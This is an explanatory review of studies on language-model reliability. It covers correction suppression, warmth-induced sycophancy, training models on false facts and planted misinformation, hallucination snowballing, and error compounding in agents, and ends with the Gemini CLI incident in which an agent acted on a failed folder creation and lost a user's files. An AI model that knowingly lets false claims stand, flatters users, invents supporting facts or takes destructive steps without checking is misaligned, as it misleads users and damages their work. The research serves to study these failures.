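### Who used the advice, and what the studies measured

| Study | User | What the user could check | Outcome measured | Result compared with no AI |
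|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bickmore | Public | Web pages, mainly with Siri | Action they said they would take | No comparison |
| Bean and colleagues | Public | The model's answer against the written scenario | Conditions named and level of care chosen | Worse on conditions, no difference on care |
| O'Sullivan and colleagues | Cardiologists | Test reports and original scans | Quality of written assessments | Fewer errors |
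| Korom and colleagues | Clinical officers | The patient and test results | Errors in visit notes | Fewer errors |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinical officers | The patient and test results | Treatment failure within 14 days | No significant difference |

AI advice did best when its users had medical training and could compare it with a patient, a scan or a chart. Wrong suggestions can still mislead clinicians. But a cardiologist who reads that a scan contains an abnormality can look at the scan, while a person with a headache can't see whether there is bleeding around their brain.

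The Kenyan tool also differed from a chatbot because it looked for mistakes in findings and decisions that clinical officers had already written down. If it missed a mistake, the patient was usually no worse off than without it. A person who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis may have no decision of their own to fall back on, so they can base their later decisions on a false answer. The tool's success with trained clinicians is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot helps people who use it alone.

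None of these studies was large enough to measure rare, severe injuries. The Kenyan trial's main analysis included 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool, and reviewers linked no serious adverse event among them to the tool. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to about one in 1,600. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the higher rate would mean about 250 serious injuries a year. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

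The studies also leave out the people for whom the case for AI advice is strongest. Everyone in the comparison groups could rely on a search engine, a clinical officer's training or a cardiologist's training. Someone with no doctor and no reliable source of information might gain much more from a chatbot than the British participants did, but would also be the least likely to find out that an answer was wrong.

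## Whether knowing the right fact leads to the right decision

Kalai and colleagues want developers to build models that decline to answer when they lack the information. For that to prevent harm, models also have to apply the information they have, and Bowen Wan's case gives a reason to doubt that they always will. ChatGPT's first response about reducing her medicine reportedly recommended medical supervision, but the plan her parents describe left out supervision. Asking the model whether people should stop lamotrigine without a doctor might not have revealed this problem.

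### The same false claim, alone and in a task

Tesla launched its Model S in 2012. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked the model DeepSeek-V3.2 to describe the car's features at its launch in 2008, and the response pointed out the mistake. They then made the same request as part of a task to write text for a literature review, in formal academic prose that kept exactly to the user's outline. This time the response described a 2008 debut as fact.

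Chen and colleagues use the term "correction suppression" for a model's failure to correct a false claim during a task when it does correct that claim if asked directly. They tested eight models on 300 false claims that a language model wrote and the researchers reviewed one by one. The claims included wrong dates, invented events and achievements credited to the wrong person. Each model received each claim by itself and then in up to ten versions of a task. The versions combined details about the user, a format for the answer and an instruction that discouraged extra comment. A language model graded the responses using a note of each error. In a sample of 200 responses, it agreed with human graders 93.5% of the time about whether the response had corrected the claim.

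The suppression rate is

claims corrected alone but accepted in a task ÷ claims corrected alone

GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of the 300 claims when they appeared on their own. It accepted 259 of those 289 when they appeared in a task, a suppression rate of 89.6%.

| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected in a task | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
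| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, did equally well when asked about the claims directly. When the claims came up in tasks, Llama corrected five times as many as GPT-5.1. A test made up only of direct questions would not have shown this difference.

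### How much the instructions matter

The highest rates depend on a strict way of counting. Chen and colleagues counted a claim as suppressed if the model treated it as fact in any of the ten versions. In a separate test with a single version of each task, GPT-5.1 accepted 30.0% of the claims and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4.0%. If each of ten versions had an independent 4% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 34%, which is close to Sonnet's suppression rate of 31.0%. The single-version rates are a better guide for a person who makes one request, while the ten-version rates matter more to a company whose chatbot will receive the same misconception from thousands of people in different words.

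The tasks also included phrases such as "no disclaimers needed", which discouraged the behaviour the researchers were looking for. Across six models, adding a mild instruction like this to the bare claim raised acceptance by an average of 10.1 percentage points. A length limit raised it by 8.9 points, and details about the user by only 0.4. Stronger wording had a much larger effect on GPT-5.1. With a 50-word limit and no such instruction, it accepted 10.3% of the claims. It accepted 61.0% when told, in effect, that the basics needed no checking, and 90.0% when asked to state everything as fact without caveats.

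The models could have done as they were told without repeating the error, because a response that simply gave the right date would have counted as a correction, with no disclaimer needed. Other false claims could not be corrected this way. One request asked for an analysis of a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic that never happened, so a model had to object or make something up.

How often this matters in practice depends on how people ask. Suppose 1,000 people each bring a false claim to GPT-5.1, 200 of them in a task like those in the single-version test and the other 800 with the claim alone. At the measured rates, the model would accept about 60 of the 200 claims and about six of the 800, since it accepted only 0.7% of claims that came alone. A developer that tested only claims that came alone would expect seven failures and get about 66. The figure of 200 is invented, and Chen and colleagues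 did not measure how often real requests look like theirs. They ran their tests between January and March 2026, so newer models may do better or worse.

### Whether the model registers the error

A model might accept a false claim because the task stops it from recognizing the error, or because it recognizes the error and produces the requested text anyway. Chen and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 134 false claims that it had corrected when they were presented alone but accepted when they were part of a task. They measured each claim's surprise, meaning how improbable its words were to the model, and found a correlation of 0.96 between the two settings. The model's internal representations of the claims were also almost identical in both.

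This evidence is weaker than it looks. Both settings contained the same false claim, and an unusual name or number can be surprising even in a true sentence. To show that the surprise reflects the error, the researchers would need to compare each claim with a true version. The setup also guarantees some of the similarity between the internal representations. A model of this kind processes text from left to right, and in the examples that Chen and colleagues print, the instruction to leave out comments comes after the claim, so it could not have changed how the model represented the words before it.

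A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's internal state when it corrected claims and its state when it accepted them, then added that difference to the model's state as it generated responses. The share of the 134 claims that the model corrected in tasks rose from zero to 58.2%. In a smaller comparison, the model corrected 50% of claims with the calculated difference added and 10% with a random change of the same size. The added difference was the same for every claim, so it contained no information about when Tesla launched a car, and any correct date in a response must have come from the model.

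Some of the gain may have come from making the model more inclined to object to anything, because refusals also counted as corrections. The change also lowered the model's score on a difficult general test from 77.6% to 61.0%. Simply instructing models to check facts was less effective. It raised corrections to 20.5% in Qwen3.5-9B and did not help Llama 3.1 8B.

### How sycophancy differs

Sycophancy can also make a model endorse a false claim it would otherwise correct, but in that case the pressure comes from the user's opinions or feelings instead of the task. The person in the Tesla example expressed no opinion about 2008 and would presumably have welcomed the right date.

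*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) tested how making a model friendlier affects its accuracy. The researchers rewrote chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the results. They then asked questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, for example that London is the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

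Most of the models do not seem to have lost the knowledge itself. Four of the five did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer that relied on these tests would have had little warning of the damage the friendlier style had done. To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on responses rewritten in a cold style. The changes in those models' error rates ranged from a 13-point drop to a 3-point rise.

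The *Science* study that Business Standard mentioned in connection with Wan's death is about a broader kind of agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 11 models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. The study's headline figure of 49% seems to be an average of the percentage-point gaps between models and people, which were 48, 51 and 47 on its three sets of questions.

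Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either an agreeable model or a critical one. Those who talked to the agreeable model rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to make amends, trusted the model more, and were more inclined to use it again. The study had no neutral model for comparison, so some of the difference may have come from the critical model changing people's minds. It also provides little evidence about factual errors, because whether someone behaved badly is harder to check than a fact. The results do suggest that users will not push developers to make models less agreeable.

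### Guess the Capital

The experiments so far examined what models write, but Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured decisions in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using a game called Guess the Capital. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then used the models' answers to pick a capital from eight cards.

The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. It never sees the cards as a set. A fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers, so a different choice can only come from different answers.

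Here is an invented board for France that uses the same kind of code as the real ones. Each row shows the answers that would indicate that city. Question 1, for example, is whether the capital of France is Paris, Rome, Cairo or Tokyo.

| Card | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
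| Madrid | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Rome | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Lima | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cairo | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Oslo | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Tokyo | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |

Any two rows differ on exactly four questions. Paris and Berlin differ on questions 1, 2, 5 and 6, so only those questions can separate them. The next table shows what happens as more of the answers switch from Paris's to Berlin's.

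| Answers that fit Berlin instead of Paris | Mismatches with Paris | Mismatches with Berlin | Mismatches with Oslo | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 4 | Paris |
| Q1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Paris |
| Q1 and Q2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Q1, Q2 and Q5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Berlin |

A single wrong answer does no harm. When cards tie, the rule chooses between them using the probabilities behind the answers. In this tie it could pick Oslo, although nobody trained the model to treat Oslo as the capital of France.

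### False answers that rarely reached the decision

Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements for each country they targeted. They compared each model with a copy that had received true statements in the same places. For the direct test, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as one about the capital of France, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the true and false capitals. The false capital got the higher probability 95.8% to 100% of the time.

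In the game, the models trained on false statements led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than their truthful copies. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False capital chosen in game, truthful copy → altered model | Right capital chosen in game, truthful copy → altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
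| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

Tian and Rizoiu use the term "audit gap" for the mismatch between a model's answers about a fact and its decisions that depend on knowing that fact. Qwen3.5-9B got 96.1% of the decisions right, though someone who saw only the direct test would expect it to get almost all of them wrong.

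The game's tolerance for a single wrong answer explains only part of the gap. On individual questions that separated the true capital from the false one, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered in line with the false capital 42.4% of the time, compared with about 28% for truthful copies. A likely reason is that the direct test used sentences much like those in the training text, while the game asked about the capital in an unfamiliar way. The true facts also had support from the models' original training, which had included them.

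Counting only the decisions in favour of Berlin, the false capital, understates the damage, though. After false training, Gemma-2-9B picked the right capital 26.4 points less often but the false one only 10.3 points more often. In the rest of its new errors, it picked other cities, as in the tie above.

### Right answers that hid a changed decision

A model can also prefer the true fact in a direct test but act on the false one when making a decision. When Tian and Rizoiu trained two small models on half as many false statements, each model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases in the direct test. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5-billion-parameter model's choice changed from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 such boards with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

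A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how close the result was. For the facts that the smaller model still got right after false training, the true capital had typically been about 100 million times as probable as the false one before the training, measured per token (a word or piece of a word). Afterward it was only about 1.2 times as probable, though the model passed both times. In the game, the model had to use each weakened fact in several less familiar questions.

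The samples show that passing the direct test does not rule out a change in the decision, but they are too small to show that passing makes no difference.

### What correcting the fact did

A model retrained on true statements can prefer the right fact and still make the wrong decision. Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements about certain capitals in Qwen2.5-1.5B's training text with false ones, then trained the model again on true statements. In three runs, the retrained model preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, however, it picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

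The corrected model chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the false capital did not cause most of these errors. The model answered "true" to 50.1% of the yes-or-no questions where that was right and 49.0% of those where it was wrong, which means its answers had become almost meaningless. Before the correction, the model had scored between 81.1% and 93.5% in the game. The correction restored the fact in one form but somehow left the model unable to use it in another.

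More training can damage a model regardless of what the text says, so Tian and Rizoiu gave the same correction to copies that had never been trained on false statements. These copies still scored 88.4%, which suggests that the cause was the combination of false training and correction.

This result may not hold for every correction. It comes from one small model, and similar tests with Llama and Gemma were uninformative because their truthful copies also lost the ability to make the decisions. How the false statements were introduced also seems to matter. When Tian and Rizoiu added them beside the true ones instead of replacing them, game accuracy after correction fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%, and the corrected models did not consistently do worse than their truthful copies. This milder result may be more relevant, since text on the web usually contains true and false statements side by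 side.

All of the capital experiments also exposed models to unusually heavy amounts of false information during training. Tian and Rizoiu report the share for two Qwen models in the main version, where false statements made up about 35% of the training text. No company would knowingly train a product that way. The game shows that a model's decisions can be inconsistent with its direct answers, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in the chatbots people use.

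### The arson story that outlived its number

Tian and Rizoiu also used a more realistic case, the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. In fact, the police had reported taking legal action, which included cautions, against 183 people, and had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the false posts, corrected versions of them, or unrelated text. The false passages made up less than 2% of the training text. The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson.

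| Training text | Answers claiming arrests for arson |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Unrelated text | 1 of 36 |

Seven of the 15 false answers gave the figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight. Some of those gave 13, 18 or 133, and one briefing stated that "13 people were arrested for arson".

To test whether the number or the wording led the models to repeat the story, Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the passages so that each varied separately. Passages about 24 "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 7 of 12 answers, even though 24 was the right number. Passages about 183 people charged led to no false claims of arrests, though 5 of 12 answers repeated the wrong number. A fact-checker who corrected only the number would have left the more damaging error, the claim of arrests, in place. People, too, often keep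 using a story after they learn that part of it was false.

Models could also stop giving a false number without making better decisions. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models trained on the false posts how many people had been charged, then applied two rules that tested whether the number was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure is 24, so both answers should be no. Between an early stage of training and the end, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to three, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Most of the 183s had turned into 133s, which are also above both limits and so give the same wrong decisions. The increase in wrong decisions came from other replies.

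The false posts caused only part of this. Models trained on unrelated text made 68 wrong decisions out of 96, and those trained on the corrected posts made 48. None of the models gave the true figure at the end. A model this small was already a poor source on the fires before training on the false posts.

### What a test of factual answers can certify

A correct answer to a direct question shows only that the model can answer that question. Such questions are still useful, since a model that cannot say whether sodium bromide is poisonous is unlikely to warn anyone about eating it. But a developer also has to test whether the model will give the warning. It could ask for a week of dinner recipes seasoned with sodium bromide, tell the model to leave out any comments, and check whether the response includes a warning anyway. Running both tests on the same fact would show whether the model lacks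 the knowledge or fails to use it, and the two problems may need different remedies.

A wrong answer is also weak evidence that a model will make the wrong decision. The altered models in Guess the Capital failed almost every direct question, yet most of them still picked the right card most of the time. A developer should still fix such a model, because the direct questions revealed real damage, even though the models chose the false capital less often than their answers suggested.

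Putting the relevant facts into the prompt may be safer than relying on what the model learned in training. In one small test, a corrected model's game score rose from 43 of 55 boards to all 55 when the prompt included the true capital. In the bushfire study, prompts that explained the difference between charges and other legal action removed the claim of arson arrests from all 12 answers, though three still gave the wrong number of people charged. This approach works only if someone knows in advance which facts will matter to the decision.

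Testing a model's decisions can also miss a false belief, because a small change in the request can determine whether the belief affects the answer. Tian and Rizoiu asked one altered model which currency people use in the capital of Chile. The model answered the Chilean peso when asked only for the currency, but when asked for the capital first, it named Berlin and then gave the euro. Across 231 such questions, three altered models gave an answer that fitted the false capital 63 times when asked for the capital first, and once when asked for the answer alone.

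## How models build on their own errors

The models trained on false capitals were misled when answering questions about currencies mainly if they had first named the false capital. Ordinary models can also go wrong because of something they have just written.

A language model generates text one token at a time, choosing each token based on everything already in the conversation, including its own previous words. It normally cannot delete what it has generated. The text does not record which of the model's statements were guesses, so a guess can shape what follows just as a fact does. Models also learn from human writing, in which later sentences mostly agree with earlier ones, so a model that has made a false statement is more likely to generate text defending it than text retracting it.

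In hallucination snowballing, a model makes further false claims to stay consistent with an earlier one. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They suspect that a mismatch between training and use contributes to it. A model is pretrained to continue text that people wrote, so it has had little practice at recovering from its own mistakes when it continues its own output in use.

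### The answer first, the reasons afterwards

Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions, 500 of each type in the table.

| Type | Example | Right answer | What a wrong answer needs as support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | Is 9677 a prime number? | Always yes | Factors that the number does not have |
| Senators | Did a senator from New Hampshire ever attend the University of Pennsylvania? | Always no | A senator who did not attend |
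| Flights | Given these 12 flights, can you get from city F to city I? | Always no | A flight that is not on the list |

These questions take several steps to answer. Someone could show by hand that 9677 is prime by trying to divide it by each of the 25 primes below 100. A language model does a limited amount of computation before each token, and theoretical results suggest this is too little to answer hard questions of these types in the first word. Yet GPT-4 began its response with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40%.

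GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the claim that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not. Because 9677 is prime, once GPT-4 had begun its response with "No", it could only retract that answer or invent factors. It did retract its answer in a few other cases.

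GPT-4 got 83.4% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60.1%, while random guessing would give about 50%. Every question of a given type had the same right answer, so a model that tended to give the other answer did very badly. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often models err on ordinary questions. Asking the same model about the false claim from each wrong answer, in a new session, gave a more useful result.

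| False claims that the model recognized in a new session | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 396 of 410 | 417 of 442 |
| Prime numbers | 125 of 339 | 346 of 374 |
| Senators | 98 of 153 | 323 of 435 |
| Average of the three rates | 67% | 87% |

(The paper gives ChatGPT's rate for senators as 68.6%, but 98 of 153 is 64.1%. If the counts are right, the average is 66%.)

So the models usually had enough knowledge to reject the false claims they had just made. This resembles correction suppression, except that the false claim is the model's own. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that a tendency to keep the text consistent caused the errors, but the comparison does not prove this. The new question was also easier, since it asked about one factor or one flight instead of the whole problem.

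Changing the prompt gives better evidence. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", the models worked through the problem before answering. GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9%, and ChatGPT's from 60.1% to 9.4%. The researchers stress that about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors still involved snowballing, but the number of snowballed errors fell from 1,086 to 55.

An error in one step of a model's reasoning can also lead to errors in later steps. In one flight problem, ChatGPT listed three flights out of city E when there were only two. In the next step, it chose the invented flight as the only promising one. In a separate session, it correctly identified that flight as nonexistent.

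### Longer answers and larger models

A biography contains many claims, and each becomes part of the text the model uses to generate the next. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured whether one unsupported claim makes another more likely. Open models wrote long answers to prompts on about 400 topics. Claude, with access to web search, then split the answers into separate claims and marked each as supported or unsupported. The table shows the results for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

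| Parameters | Next claim unsupported, after a supported claim | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The figures come only from answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, because a model that knows nothing about a subject may get its whole answer wrong, which would look like one error causing the next. When the other answers are included, the ratio for the largest of the four models is 2.85. Leaving them out reduces the problem but does not remove it, because an answer can still have an easy part and a hard part.

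Chakrabarti concludes that errors compound more strongly in larger models, but the ratio of the error rate after an unsupported claim to the rate after a supported one overstates this trend. The smallest model was already wrong 74% of the time after a supported claim, so its ratio could not have gone above 1.35. In percentage points, the error rate rises after an unsupported claim by 6 for the smallest model and by 20, 21 and 21 for the others. On that measure, compounding hardly grows beyond 1.7 billion parameters.

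The same caution applies to Chakrabarti's claim that larger models are "less reliable". On these prompts, 11.1% of the 32-billion-parameter model's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer, and the reported 152.8% increase implies about 28% by the end. The smallest model's rate rose by only 13.9%, but that took it from 63.0% to about 72%, so a reader would still be much better off with the larger model at the end of an answer.

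Errors may also become more common towards the end of a text for reasons unrelated to snowballing. A biography often starts with what the person is famous for and moves on to details that few sources mention. A model is more likely to get those details wrong, regardless of what it wrote earlier.

To look for a causal effect, Chakrabarti ran a larger model alongside a smaller one. Where their probabilities diverged sharply, Chakrabarti made the smaller model less likely to pick tokens on which the disagreement was far from its average, while keeping that average the same. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% in six models, so the models could have avoided many of their later errors. But the method uses a better-informed model as the smaller one writes its answer, and some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge. The experiment therefore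 does not show how many later errors the first one caused.

### Why the model's uncertainty fades

A model's uncertainty is less useful as a warning because it doesn't last as long as the error. Chakrabarti measured it by how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Uncertainty rose sharply at the first unsupported claim in an answer, then fell halfway back in less than one token.

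GPT-4 claimed that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, attended Dartmouth College, which he did not. This mistake suggests why models build on their own errors. Before naming a college, a model may have a dozen plausible options and give each a low probability. After "Dartmouth", the next word is almost certain to be "College", so the model has high confidence in how the sentence continues even though the sentence is false. Anything it adds about Smith's student days will then assume that he went to Dartmouth.

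The disagreement with a larger model lasted longer. Its spread took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to fall by half, which is still only a few words, while the false claim stays in the conversation permanently.

This weakens tests like the five-answer check on the Apple model. Chakrabarti tried a related measure called semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers. It was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for those that started a run of errors. Lower entropy is a weaker warning of error, so the measure worked less well on the more common kind of unsupported claim. In the four Qwen models, 10,900 unsupported claims followed another and 2,858 started a run.

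Chakrabarti's study is a single-author preprint. Nobody else has yet confirmed its findings, and no person checked Claude's labels. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the ratio of 1.71 comes from one with 8 billion. All of them ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The results may not carry over to the largest current models, which usually reason before they answer.

### Errors planted in a conversation

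Researchers can separate the effect of an earlier error from the difficulty of the subject by planting the error themselves. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models. Three of them, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted geometry problems in conversations that already contained a wrong answer. Their accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier response, and by 39% when the user suggested it.

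In three small open models, planting an error once lowered accuracy on multiple-choice tests by 10% to 42%, and planting it five times lowered accuracy by 24% to 62%. The models often repeated the planted answer instead of choosing a different wrong one. On difficult science questions with four options, 70% of the wrong answers from one of Google's Gemma models matched the planted one after it had appeared twice, and 99% matched after it had appeared ten times. If the model had picked at random among the three wrong options, a third would have matched.

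Nam and colleagues chose the planted options at random, so the errors were often ones the model would not have made by itself. Reliably solving a problem in a fresh conversation also gave a model little protection against getting it wrong in a contaminated one.

The models also became more consistent as they went wrong. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each science question and measured their variety on a scale from 0, where all 50 are the same, to 2, where the four options are equally common. One Qwen model's score fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after five planted answers. A user who repeated a question within such a conversation would get the same answer almost every time and might mistake that consistency for knowledge.

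Models' tendency to agree with users cannot explain all of this. On controversial questions, the three large models switched to the opposite of their usual view in 28% of responses when the conversation presented the opposite view as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when the user supported it. In programming tasks, the user's errors did more damage than the model's. Which kind of error matters more seems to depend on the task.

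Nam and colleagues then trained three small models on conversations with planted errors, rewarding right answers. Compared with ordinary training of the same kind, this raised accuracy by 43% when the planted errors appeared as the model's own and by 60% when they came from the user. It did not reliably help the models correct mistakes they had made themselves. A model that gets a problem wrong without a planted error may not know how to solve it, in which case ignoring the mistake does not help.

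### When errors add up over many steps

A person who receives a snowballed answer can still question it before doing anything. An agent may act on the error at once and then take a hundred more steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple formula. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing t steps without an error is

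pᵗ

At 99% per step, the chance of 100 perfect steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Turning the formula round gives the number of steps, H, at which the chance of a perfect run falls to s:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693, so a small improvement in accuracy per step makes the agent useful for jobs ten times as long.

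The formula assumes that an error does not affect the accuracy of later steps and that the agent never corrects one. The next table relaxes these assumptions for a 100-step task, using invented numbers. In the middle row, the chance of an error rises from 1% to 5% after the first error. The agent in the last row has the same weakness, but it tests each result and immediately repairs nine errors in ten.

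| | Chance of no lasting error | Average number of lasting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 37% | 1.0 |
| Errors that make later ones likelier | 37% | 2.5 |
| The same, with testing and repair | 90% | 0.1 |

The top two rows have the same 37% because snowballing can only start after a first error. In the other 63% of runs, it turns one error into several. This matters a lot if the task can survive one error but not three, and makes no difference if any error ruins the task. Testing improves both columns without making the model better at the individual steps.

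Sinha and colleagues tested whether real models behave like the middle row. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models got the first step right almost every time. By turn 15, without step-by-step reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best in its group, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

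The researchers then replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurately the models added at turn 100. The score at that turn depended only on whether the model updated the total correctly, so an earlier wrong total could not lower it directly. The largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they too did worse when it had some, so size alone did not solve the problem.

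Reasoning before each answer stopped the Qwen3 models in this test from building on their own errors. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues also suggest that rewarding a model for success during training makes it less likely to continue whatever pattern is in the preceding text.

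Adding numbers is much simpler than most work people would give an agent, so the researchers also looked for the problem in records of failed agent runs from three more realistic tests. They judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA, which sets research questions, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% in ALFWorld, a simulated household. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These are rough estimates because it is hard to tell exactly which step in such a run was wrong.

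Agents can also pass errors to each other. An agent receives another agent's report as text in its prompt, much as the models in Nam and colleagues' experiments received a wrong suggestion from a user. Those experiments suggest that the receiving agent would often accept an error in the report, though they did not test agents working together. The report may also leave out the evidence for its claims. If it says only "The backup is complete", the receiving agent can't tell whether the other agent inspected the backup or just issued the command to make it.

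### The folder that was not there

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the cybersecurity company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming agent. He said he was not a developer, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which quotes the news site Mashable. He wanted to rename a folder and move its contents to a new one. A WinBuzzer report in the AI Incident Database describes what followed.

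1. Gemini correctly told Gupta that it could not rename the folder it was working in. It proposed making a new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, so there was no new folder.
3. Gemini did not register the failure and continued as if the folder existed.
4. It ran commands to move the files into the folder.

The false premise was that the new folder existed. If it had been true, moving the files would have been correct, and each later command would have made sense. Gemini inferred the premise from its own command, not from anything it had been told.

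When Gemini looked for the files, it found the project folder empty. In its final message, Gemini wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", that it had wrongly treated the moves as successful, and that the files were now in "an unknown location". The message is reproduced in a comment on *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, a Hacker News discussion that Gupta started as anuraag2601.

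The message is a reconstruction, and the word "likely" marks part of it as a guess. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* gives a different account, in which the move commands overwrote all but one of the files. That is plausible because on Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist can rename the file to the missing folder's name. If several files are renamed this way in turn, each can replace the one before, leaving only the last. In that case, most of the files no longer existed, rather than being in an unknown location.

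The evidence comes from Gupta and the agent's own output. According to an editor's note in the AI Incident Database, he also published what he presented as a full record of the session. The database attributes the account of the loss to him and includes no confirmation of it.

### Checks that break the chain

Gemini could have discovered the problem by listing the contents of the parent folder after it ran `mkdir`. A listing comes from the computer's file system and does not depend on what the model has written. Suppose that creating a folder fails once in 10,000 attempts, that a listing always reveals the failure, and that losing the files would destroy ten hours of the user's work. Skipping the listing would then lose an average of 3.6 seconds of work per attempt, so the listing is worthwhile if it takes less time than that, and it normally takes a fraction of a second.

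Telling a model to review its own work is much less dependable. Sinha and colleagues instructed models to recheck the running total on every turn before adding the next number. Google's Gemma models improved at first, but the extra text soon filled the limited space for the conversation, and their accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

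Having an agent write down where it is in a task can help. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models kept an accurate count when they wrote the number out at each step. In an earlier study by Pai and Xian, models had to keep track of the round without writing it down, and they lost their place. But the written count only had to go up by one each time, which is far easier than Sinha and colleagues' task. A written record can also be wrong. If an agent writes "folder created" without checking and the folder doesn't exist, the record makes the mistake easier to find but doesn't prevent it.

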